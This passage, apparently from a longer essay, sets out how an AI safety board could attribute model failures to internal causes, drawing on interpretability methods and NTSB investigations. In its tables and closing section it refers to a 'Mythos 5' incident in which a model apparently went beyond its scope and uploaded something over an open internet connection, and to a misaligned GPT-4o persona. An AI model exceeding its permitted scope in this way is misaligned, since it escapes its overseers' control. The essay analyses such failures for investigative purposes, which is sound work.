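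The NTSB reconsiders a probable cause only if someone presents new evidence or shows that its findings are wrong. In 2013, a group that included former investigators and victims' relatives submitted a new analysis of old radar data from TWA Flight 800, which they believed showed debris moving too fast for a fuel explosion. The NTSB's *Response to Petition for Reconsideration* (2014) rejected the analysis because the group had mistaken the radar's resolution for its accuracy and so underestimated the error in its bearings about tenfold. The group also submitted 20 more witness summaries, but these raised the share of witnesses who had seen a streak of light only from 35% to 35.2%.

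For a model failure, the most important new evidence might be a better interpretation of activations that investigators already had. An AI safety board that reopened cases only for new data could leave a mistaken diagnosis in place even after the tools to correct it existed.

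## What a partial explanation must show before it names one cause

The NTSB could name a fuel-tank explosion as the cause of the Flight 800 crash without knowing what ignited the fuel, because it had narrowed down what else could have broken up the aircraft. An investigator who wants to name one mechanism inside a model as the cause of a failure must likewise narrow down how the unexplained parts of the network could have caused it. Without that step, a partial explanation can show that a mechanism contributed to the failure, but rarely that it was the cause.

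### Why a partial explanation can be enough

No causal explanation is complete. A fire needs oxygen, but a report on a house fire can leave that out and name a faulty heater as the cause, because people usually want to know why this house burned and the one next door didn't. Both houses contained oxygen.

The philosopher Peter Lipton developed this idea in *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991). He argued that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we must cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second. Lipton once asked his three-year-old son why he had thrown his food on the floor, and the boy said he was full. That explained why he hadn't eaten the food, but not why he had thrown it rather than left it on his plate.

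Questions about models can be ambiguous in the same way. The "known answer" features help explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku named a paper by Andrej Karpathy instead of declining, but not why it named that paper instead of another.

Patching applies this contrast by copying activations from a harmless run into a harmful one. Copying a component's activation changes nothing if it is the same in both runs, so the explanation can leave that component out. This saves a lot of work, since much of what a model computes to write grammatical English is probably similar in both runs. But the comparison also hides any cause the two runs share, as may have happened with the object in GPT-2 small's name errors.

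A contrast between two runs doesn't establish causation by itself, since the runs can differ in many ways. James Woodward argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that X is a cause of Y if changing X, without affecting Y by any other route, would change Y. Testing this doesn't require knowing the mechanism. Doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain long before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it works. Likewise, an investigator could establish that a feature caused a harmful reply without knowing how later layers used it. Woodward's condition is hard to meet, though, because an edit that pushes the model into a state it never normally enters has changed more than X.

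In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), a book about explanation in neuroscience, Carl Craver accepts that a description of a mechanism can be useful even if it has gaps. But he distinguishes a mechanism that could produce a behaviour from the one that actually does. If a circuit reproduces a harmful reply by itself, that is evidence only that the circuit could produce the reply.

### Several explanations that fit the same data

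The unexplained part of a network may contain another cause of the same behavior. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A network receives an input of 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the network outputs 1 if either copy is 1.

| Circuit | Matches the network on both inputs | Right when researchers force A to 1 | Right when researchers force B to 1 |
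|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Yes | Yes | No |
| B only | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three circuits match the network's normal behaviour, and choosing the smallest doesn't settle which is right, because A and B are interchangeable. Extra experiments can distinguish the circuits. For example, if we force A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but a circuit that contains only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both components predicts every result, so an output of 1 normally has two sufficient causes.

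The paper also points out that dropping an experiment never reduces the number of explanations that fit perfectly, and may increase it. This is a problem for the argument from contrast. A narrow question needs a shorter answer, but if the investigator also runs fewer experiments, more rival answers may fit. It is safer to ask a narrow question and test the answer with a wide range of experiments.

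Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted competing explanations in real networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and then tested every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations as a series of logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms, searched for places where the network might implement them, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

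As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of competing circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

These networks are so small that the result may not carry over to language models. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so matching all of them is a weak test. Networks that learned several tasks at once also had fewer interpretations, and language models learn many tasks. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why.

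There is evidence that GPT-2 contains more than one circuit that can perform the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched repeatedly for circuits that perform the indirect-object task, and penalised each new search for reusing connections that earlier searches had found. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, shared only 96. Each chose the right name on every test prompt when the researchers set all other connections to zero. Removing either circuit from the full model cut accuracy to about 46%, roughly what guessing would achieve. An investigator who had found only one circuit would have had good reason to call it the mechanism, without knowing that another could also perform the task.

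Because the search could select from more than 32,000 connections, it may have assembled routes that the intact model doesn't use. It also rewarded right answers, so the result doesn't show whether the two circuits would agree about an error.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains several mechanisms for one task, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues interpret the varied circuits they found as samples of a single mechanism. In either case, an investigator would do better to name a cause that the different circuits share, such as interference from the object, than a particular set of attention heads.

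*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also distinguishes between measuring an intervention's effect and locating a mechanism. Once researchers have specified an intervention, there is one correct answer to how it changes the output, whatever else the network contains. The data may still not settle whether the mechanism is located in the component they changed. Researchers can therefore be justified in concluding that resetting a feature stopped a harmful reply, even if they can't conclude that the feature is the mechanism behind harmful replies.

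### Plausible findings in random networks

A method can also find an explanation where there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so by chance some appeared to respond.

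The 2025 paper reports something similar in BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers trained probes to tell from the model's activations whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing. But probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random parameters also did well, and the probes on the real model did not beat them by a statistically significant margin at any layer. A random network still carries information about which words a review contains, and that was probably enough for the probes.

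Other findings passed this comparison, so the control doesn't reject everything. BERT's middle layers were better than the random copies at revealing parts of speech. The last layers of Pythia-160M, a small open model, were better at revealing where places are on a map.

Probes only detect information, but methods that intervene on a network can also give misleading results. The paper cites a proof that existing methods for matching an algorithm to a network's internal states can, in general, find matches even in random networks.

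A random network wouldn't have caused the incident, so an investigator needs a different control. The investigator could apply the whole procedure to a run in which nothing went wrong, without telling the analysts which run it is. If they confidently identify a harmful mechanism there too, their finding is weak evidence about what caused the incident.

### Five tests for a named cause

These arguments suggest five tests that a finding should pass before it names a single cause:

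1. The proposed cause reproduces the actual failure.
2. Removing it stops the failure.
3. Putting it into a run that didn't fail produces the failure.
4. Random changes of the same kind and size don't have these effects.
5. The parts left out of the explanation could not have decided the outcome.

Reproducing the failure should mean getting the same wrong output on the incident's own prompt and on variations of it. But the result can depend heavily on the scoring method. In *CircuitKIT* (2026), three related search methods found circuits for the indirect-object task that all scored 1.0 on a patching test. When the researchers set everything outside the circuits to zero, the scores were 0.88, 0.70 and 0.22. A circuit from another method did well on both tests without including any attention head from the published circuit. (Most of its components were MLP blocks, which the published circuit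 doesn't try to describe, so the two may not be rivals.)

Removing a component often fails to stop an output that has backups or more causes than it needs, so a negative result doesn't rule out that component as a cause. A positive result can also mislead. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a toy circuit in which one component carries the answer and two others cancel each other out. Removing only one of those two breaks the circuit because nothing cancels the other, but removing both leaves it working. Each therefore passes the but-for test, although the pair adds nothing to the answer. Removal can also stop a harmful reply by damaging the model in general, so investigators should check that the model still does everything else it did before.

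Restoring a suspected cause to the run it was removed from proves little, because that only undoes the edit. A more informative test is to add it to a comparable run that didn't fail, as OpenAI did when it steered an aligned model with the toxic persona feature. This test can mislead if the insertion is stronger than anything in the original failure, or if it causes the failure through a mechanism the model hadn't been using. A real cause can also fail the test if other necessary conditions are missing, just as a match won't start a fire without oxygen.

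*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) illustrates the test against random changes. It studies a model that classifies jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce in physics experiments. A circuit of six attention heads scored 0.953 on a measure of accuracy for which guessing gives 0.5. Of 200 random sets of six heads, 8 did at least as well. The dead-salmon paper's formula for comparisons with random networks can be used here too:

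p = (1 + random results at least as good) / (1 + random trials)

This gives 9/201, or about 4.5%, which most researchers would call significant. But the model has 16 heads, which form 8,008 possible sets of six. If the sample is representative, about 320 of those sets work as well as the named circuit, so beating most random sets doesn't show that the circuit is the only explanation.

The comparison with random directions also has to repeat the search, by testing as many directions as the investigators tested features and keeping the best one. Suppose they test 1,000 features and report the one that best stops the failure. If each random direction has a 0.1% chance of stopping it, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 would.

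### Limiting what the left-out parts could do

The fifth test can be written as a condition on scores. Suppose the harmful token leads by m, and resetting the named cause to its value in a harmless run lowers that lead by c. Let r be the most that any combination of left-out parts could lower the lead if researchers reset them in the same way. They hold the named cause at its recorded value while doing this, because otherwise the components that feed into it would count as rivals. The named cause then passes if

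c > m > r

The first half is the but-for test, and the second half means that no combination of left-out parts could have reversed the output. In the example of the fifty-one components, m is 1.45. If an investigator names the large component as the cause, c is 0.5, which is less than m, and r is 5.0, which is more than m, so the finding fails both halves.

One experiment can measure c, but r is much harder to measure. Resetting all the left-out parts at once is not enough, because parts that push in opposite directions can cancel each other out. Testing every combination is impractical, since even 20 parts can be combined in more than a million ways.

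A diagnostic in *AtP* (2024), a paper on attribution patching, offers a partial solution. Attribution patching uses the model's gradients to estimate every component's effect at once, instead of patching components one at a time. It is fast but can overlook important components. The diagnostic estimates how important an overlooked component could be:

1. Researchers patch many random subsets of components, giving every component the same chance of being in each subset.
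2. For each component, they take the average effect of the subsets that include it and subtract the average effect of those that don't. The difference estimates the component's own effect.
3. They use a statistical test to find the smallest limit that, at a chosen level of confidence, no component outside their list exceeds.

*AtP* calculates such limits for everything outside the 1,024 top-ranked components, at confidence levels of up to 99.9%. But the limits apply to the largest single component missed by the list, not to all the missed components together. For the fifty-one components, a limit of 0.1 would be correct for each of the small ones, even though together they add 5.0. The diagnostic also assumes that effects roughly add up, which may not hold when there is self-repair.

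An investigator could learn more by patching random subsets of only the left-out parts and recording whether the output changes. In the example, a subset that included each small component with a probability of one half would almost always reverse the output, showing that the large component was not the only cause. If none of 300 random subsets reversed the output, the investigator could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such subsets would, though a rare combination that reverses it could still exist.

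Two later papers on attribution patching improve the estimates for individual components. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compare the main term that attribution patching ignores with the estimate. If the two are about equal, the true effect could have a very different size or the opposite sign, so they recalculate it. They note that patching components together adds an interaction for every pair, or almost half a million for 1,000 components.

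Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use a few exact measurements to correct the remaining estimates. They warn that accurate individual estimates don't guarantee that a circuit is faithful when researchers intervene on many components together. *Certified Circuits* (2026) gives a statistical guarantee that small changes to the dataset would not add components to the circuit or remove them.

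Hadad and colleagues come closest to limiting the combined effect. They require a circuit's output to stay close to the full network's, whatever values the left-out parts take over a continuous range of inputs:

|circuit(x, rest = α) − network(x)| ≤ δ for every possible α

Here x is the input, α is a set of values for the left-out parts, and δ is the largest difference the researchers will accept. Software for verifying neural networks then tries to prove that the condition holds. When the researchers built circuits in the usual way, replacing the rest with zeros or averages, only 33% to 63% of the circuits met the condition, depending on the dataset and the replacement. Circuits built to meet it were about the same size, but finding one took up to an hour and a half instead of less than a second. The networks were small image-recognition models, and verification software is still too limited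 for the largest models. For a large language model, an investigator can estimate the combined effect by sampling but can't yet prove a limit on it.

### How the earlier findings do on the tests

A dash in this table means that the evidence described earlier doesn't settle the point.

| Finding | Reproduces the failure | Removal stops it | Insertion produces it | Beats random changes | Left-out parts limited |
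|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak combined push (Llama3-8B arithmetic errors) | – | – | – | – | No |
| Toxic persona feature (misaligned GPT-4o) | – | Almost, in some models | Yes | Yes, for similar features in open models | No |
| "Known answer" features (Haiku on Karpathy) | Only with error nodes | Yes, at high strength | Yes, at high strength | – | No |
| Information about the object (GPT-2 small name errors) | 53% of errors | 107 of 137 prompts, in a reduced circuit | 120 of 137 prompts, in a reduced circuit | Yes, for the repair as a whole | No |
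| Open internet connection (Mythos 5 upload) | In 45% to 77% of reruns | Yes | Not by itself | – | No |
| Missing alignment environments (Mythos 5) | – | Bias scores fell, upload not retested | – | – | No |
| Tank explosion (Flight 800) | Partly, in tank tests | – | – | – | Yes, for bombs and missiles |
| Distracted operator (Tempe) | – | Yes, by calculation | – | – | No, better software would also have prevented the crash |

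The only positive entry in the last column comes from an accident in which known physics limited what the missing evidence could contain. The findings about a model's internals do best on insertion and removal, which are enough to identify a cause but can't rule out others.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that rival explanations don't matter if the chosen one lets people predict and control the model. That is reasonable for many purposes, and a developer shouldn't delay a fix until someone has bounded the effect of every unexplained component. But it is only a partial answer for a safety board, because a model whose failure has two sufficient causes can fail again after the developer removes one.

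### Wordings and the evidence for each

The wording of a finding should depend on which tests it has passed.

| Wording | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "The cause" | All five tests, on the incident itself | No finding about a model's internals so far; the tank explosion comes closest |
| "A cause" | Removal stops the failure and matched random changes don't, but there may be other causes | The open internet connection in the Mythos 5 upload |
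| "One of several sufficient causes" | Removing it alone changes nothing, but each cause is enough without the others | Components A and B in the two-copy network |
| "The most likely of the causes examined" | It fits the evidence better than the listed alternatives, but the list may be incomplete | The short circuit on Flight 800 |
| "A contributing factor" | Removal makes the failure less likely or less severe by a stated amount, and by more than random changes do | The lack of a scope reminder three turns before Mythos 5 acted |
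| "A possible mechanism" | It could have produced the failure or was present at the time, but no intervention connects the two | Unwritten doubt in Mythos 5's activations |
| "Undetermined" | No candidate passes, or the tests conflict | Why the Tempe car's software kept changing its classification |

The line between a cause and a contributing factor needs a rule, because removal often makes a failure rarer without stopping it. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000), provide one. Suppose the failure occurs in a share f of reruns with the suspected cause and a smaller share g without it, and the reruns differ in nothing else. The probability that removing the cause would have prevented the recorded failure is then at least

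(f − g) / f

If removing a suspected cause lowers the failure rate from 45% to 30%, the removal prevents at least one third of the original failures. If the rate falls to 20%, it prevents at least about 56%. A report could reasonably require this minimum to be above one half before calling something a cause, so removal would have to more than halve the failure rate. Some US courts reason similarly about toxic substances. If exposure more than doubles the risk of an illness, they accept that it more likely than not caused a particular patient's illness.

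Under this rule, the lack of a scope reminder immediately before the harmful action counts as a cause in Mythos 5, because its minimum is 90%, but the lack of one three turns earlier has a minimum of only 40% and is therefore just a contributing factor.

Investigators who report a cause as "undetermined" should still state which causes they excluded, which tests the remaining candidates failed, and whether their methods worked on the incident's prompt.
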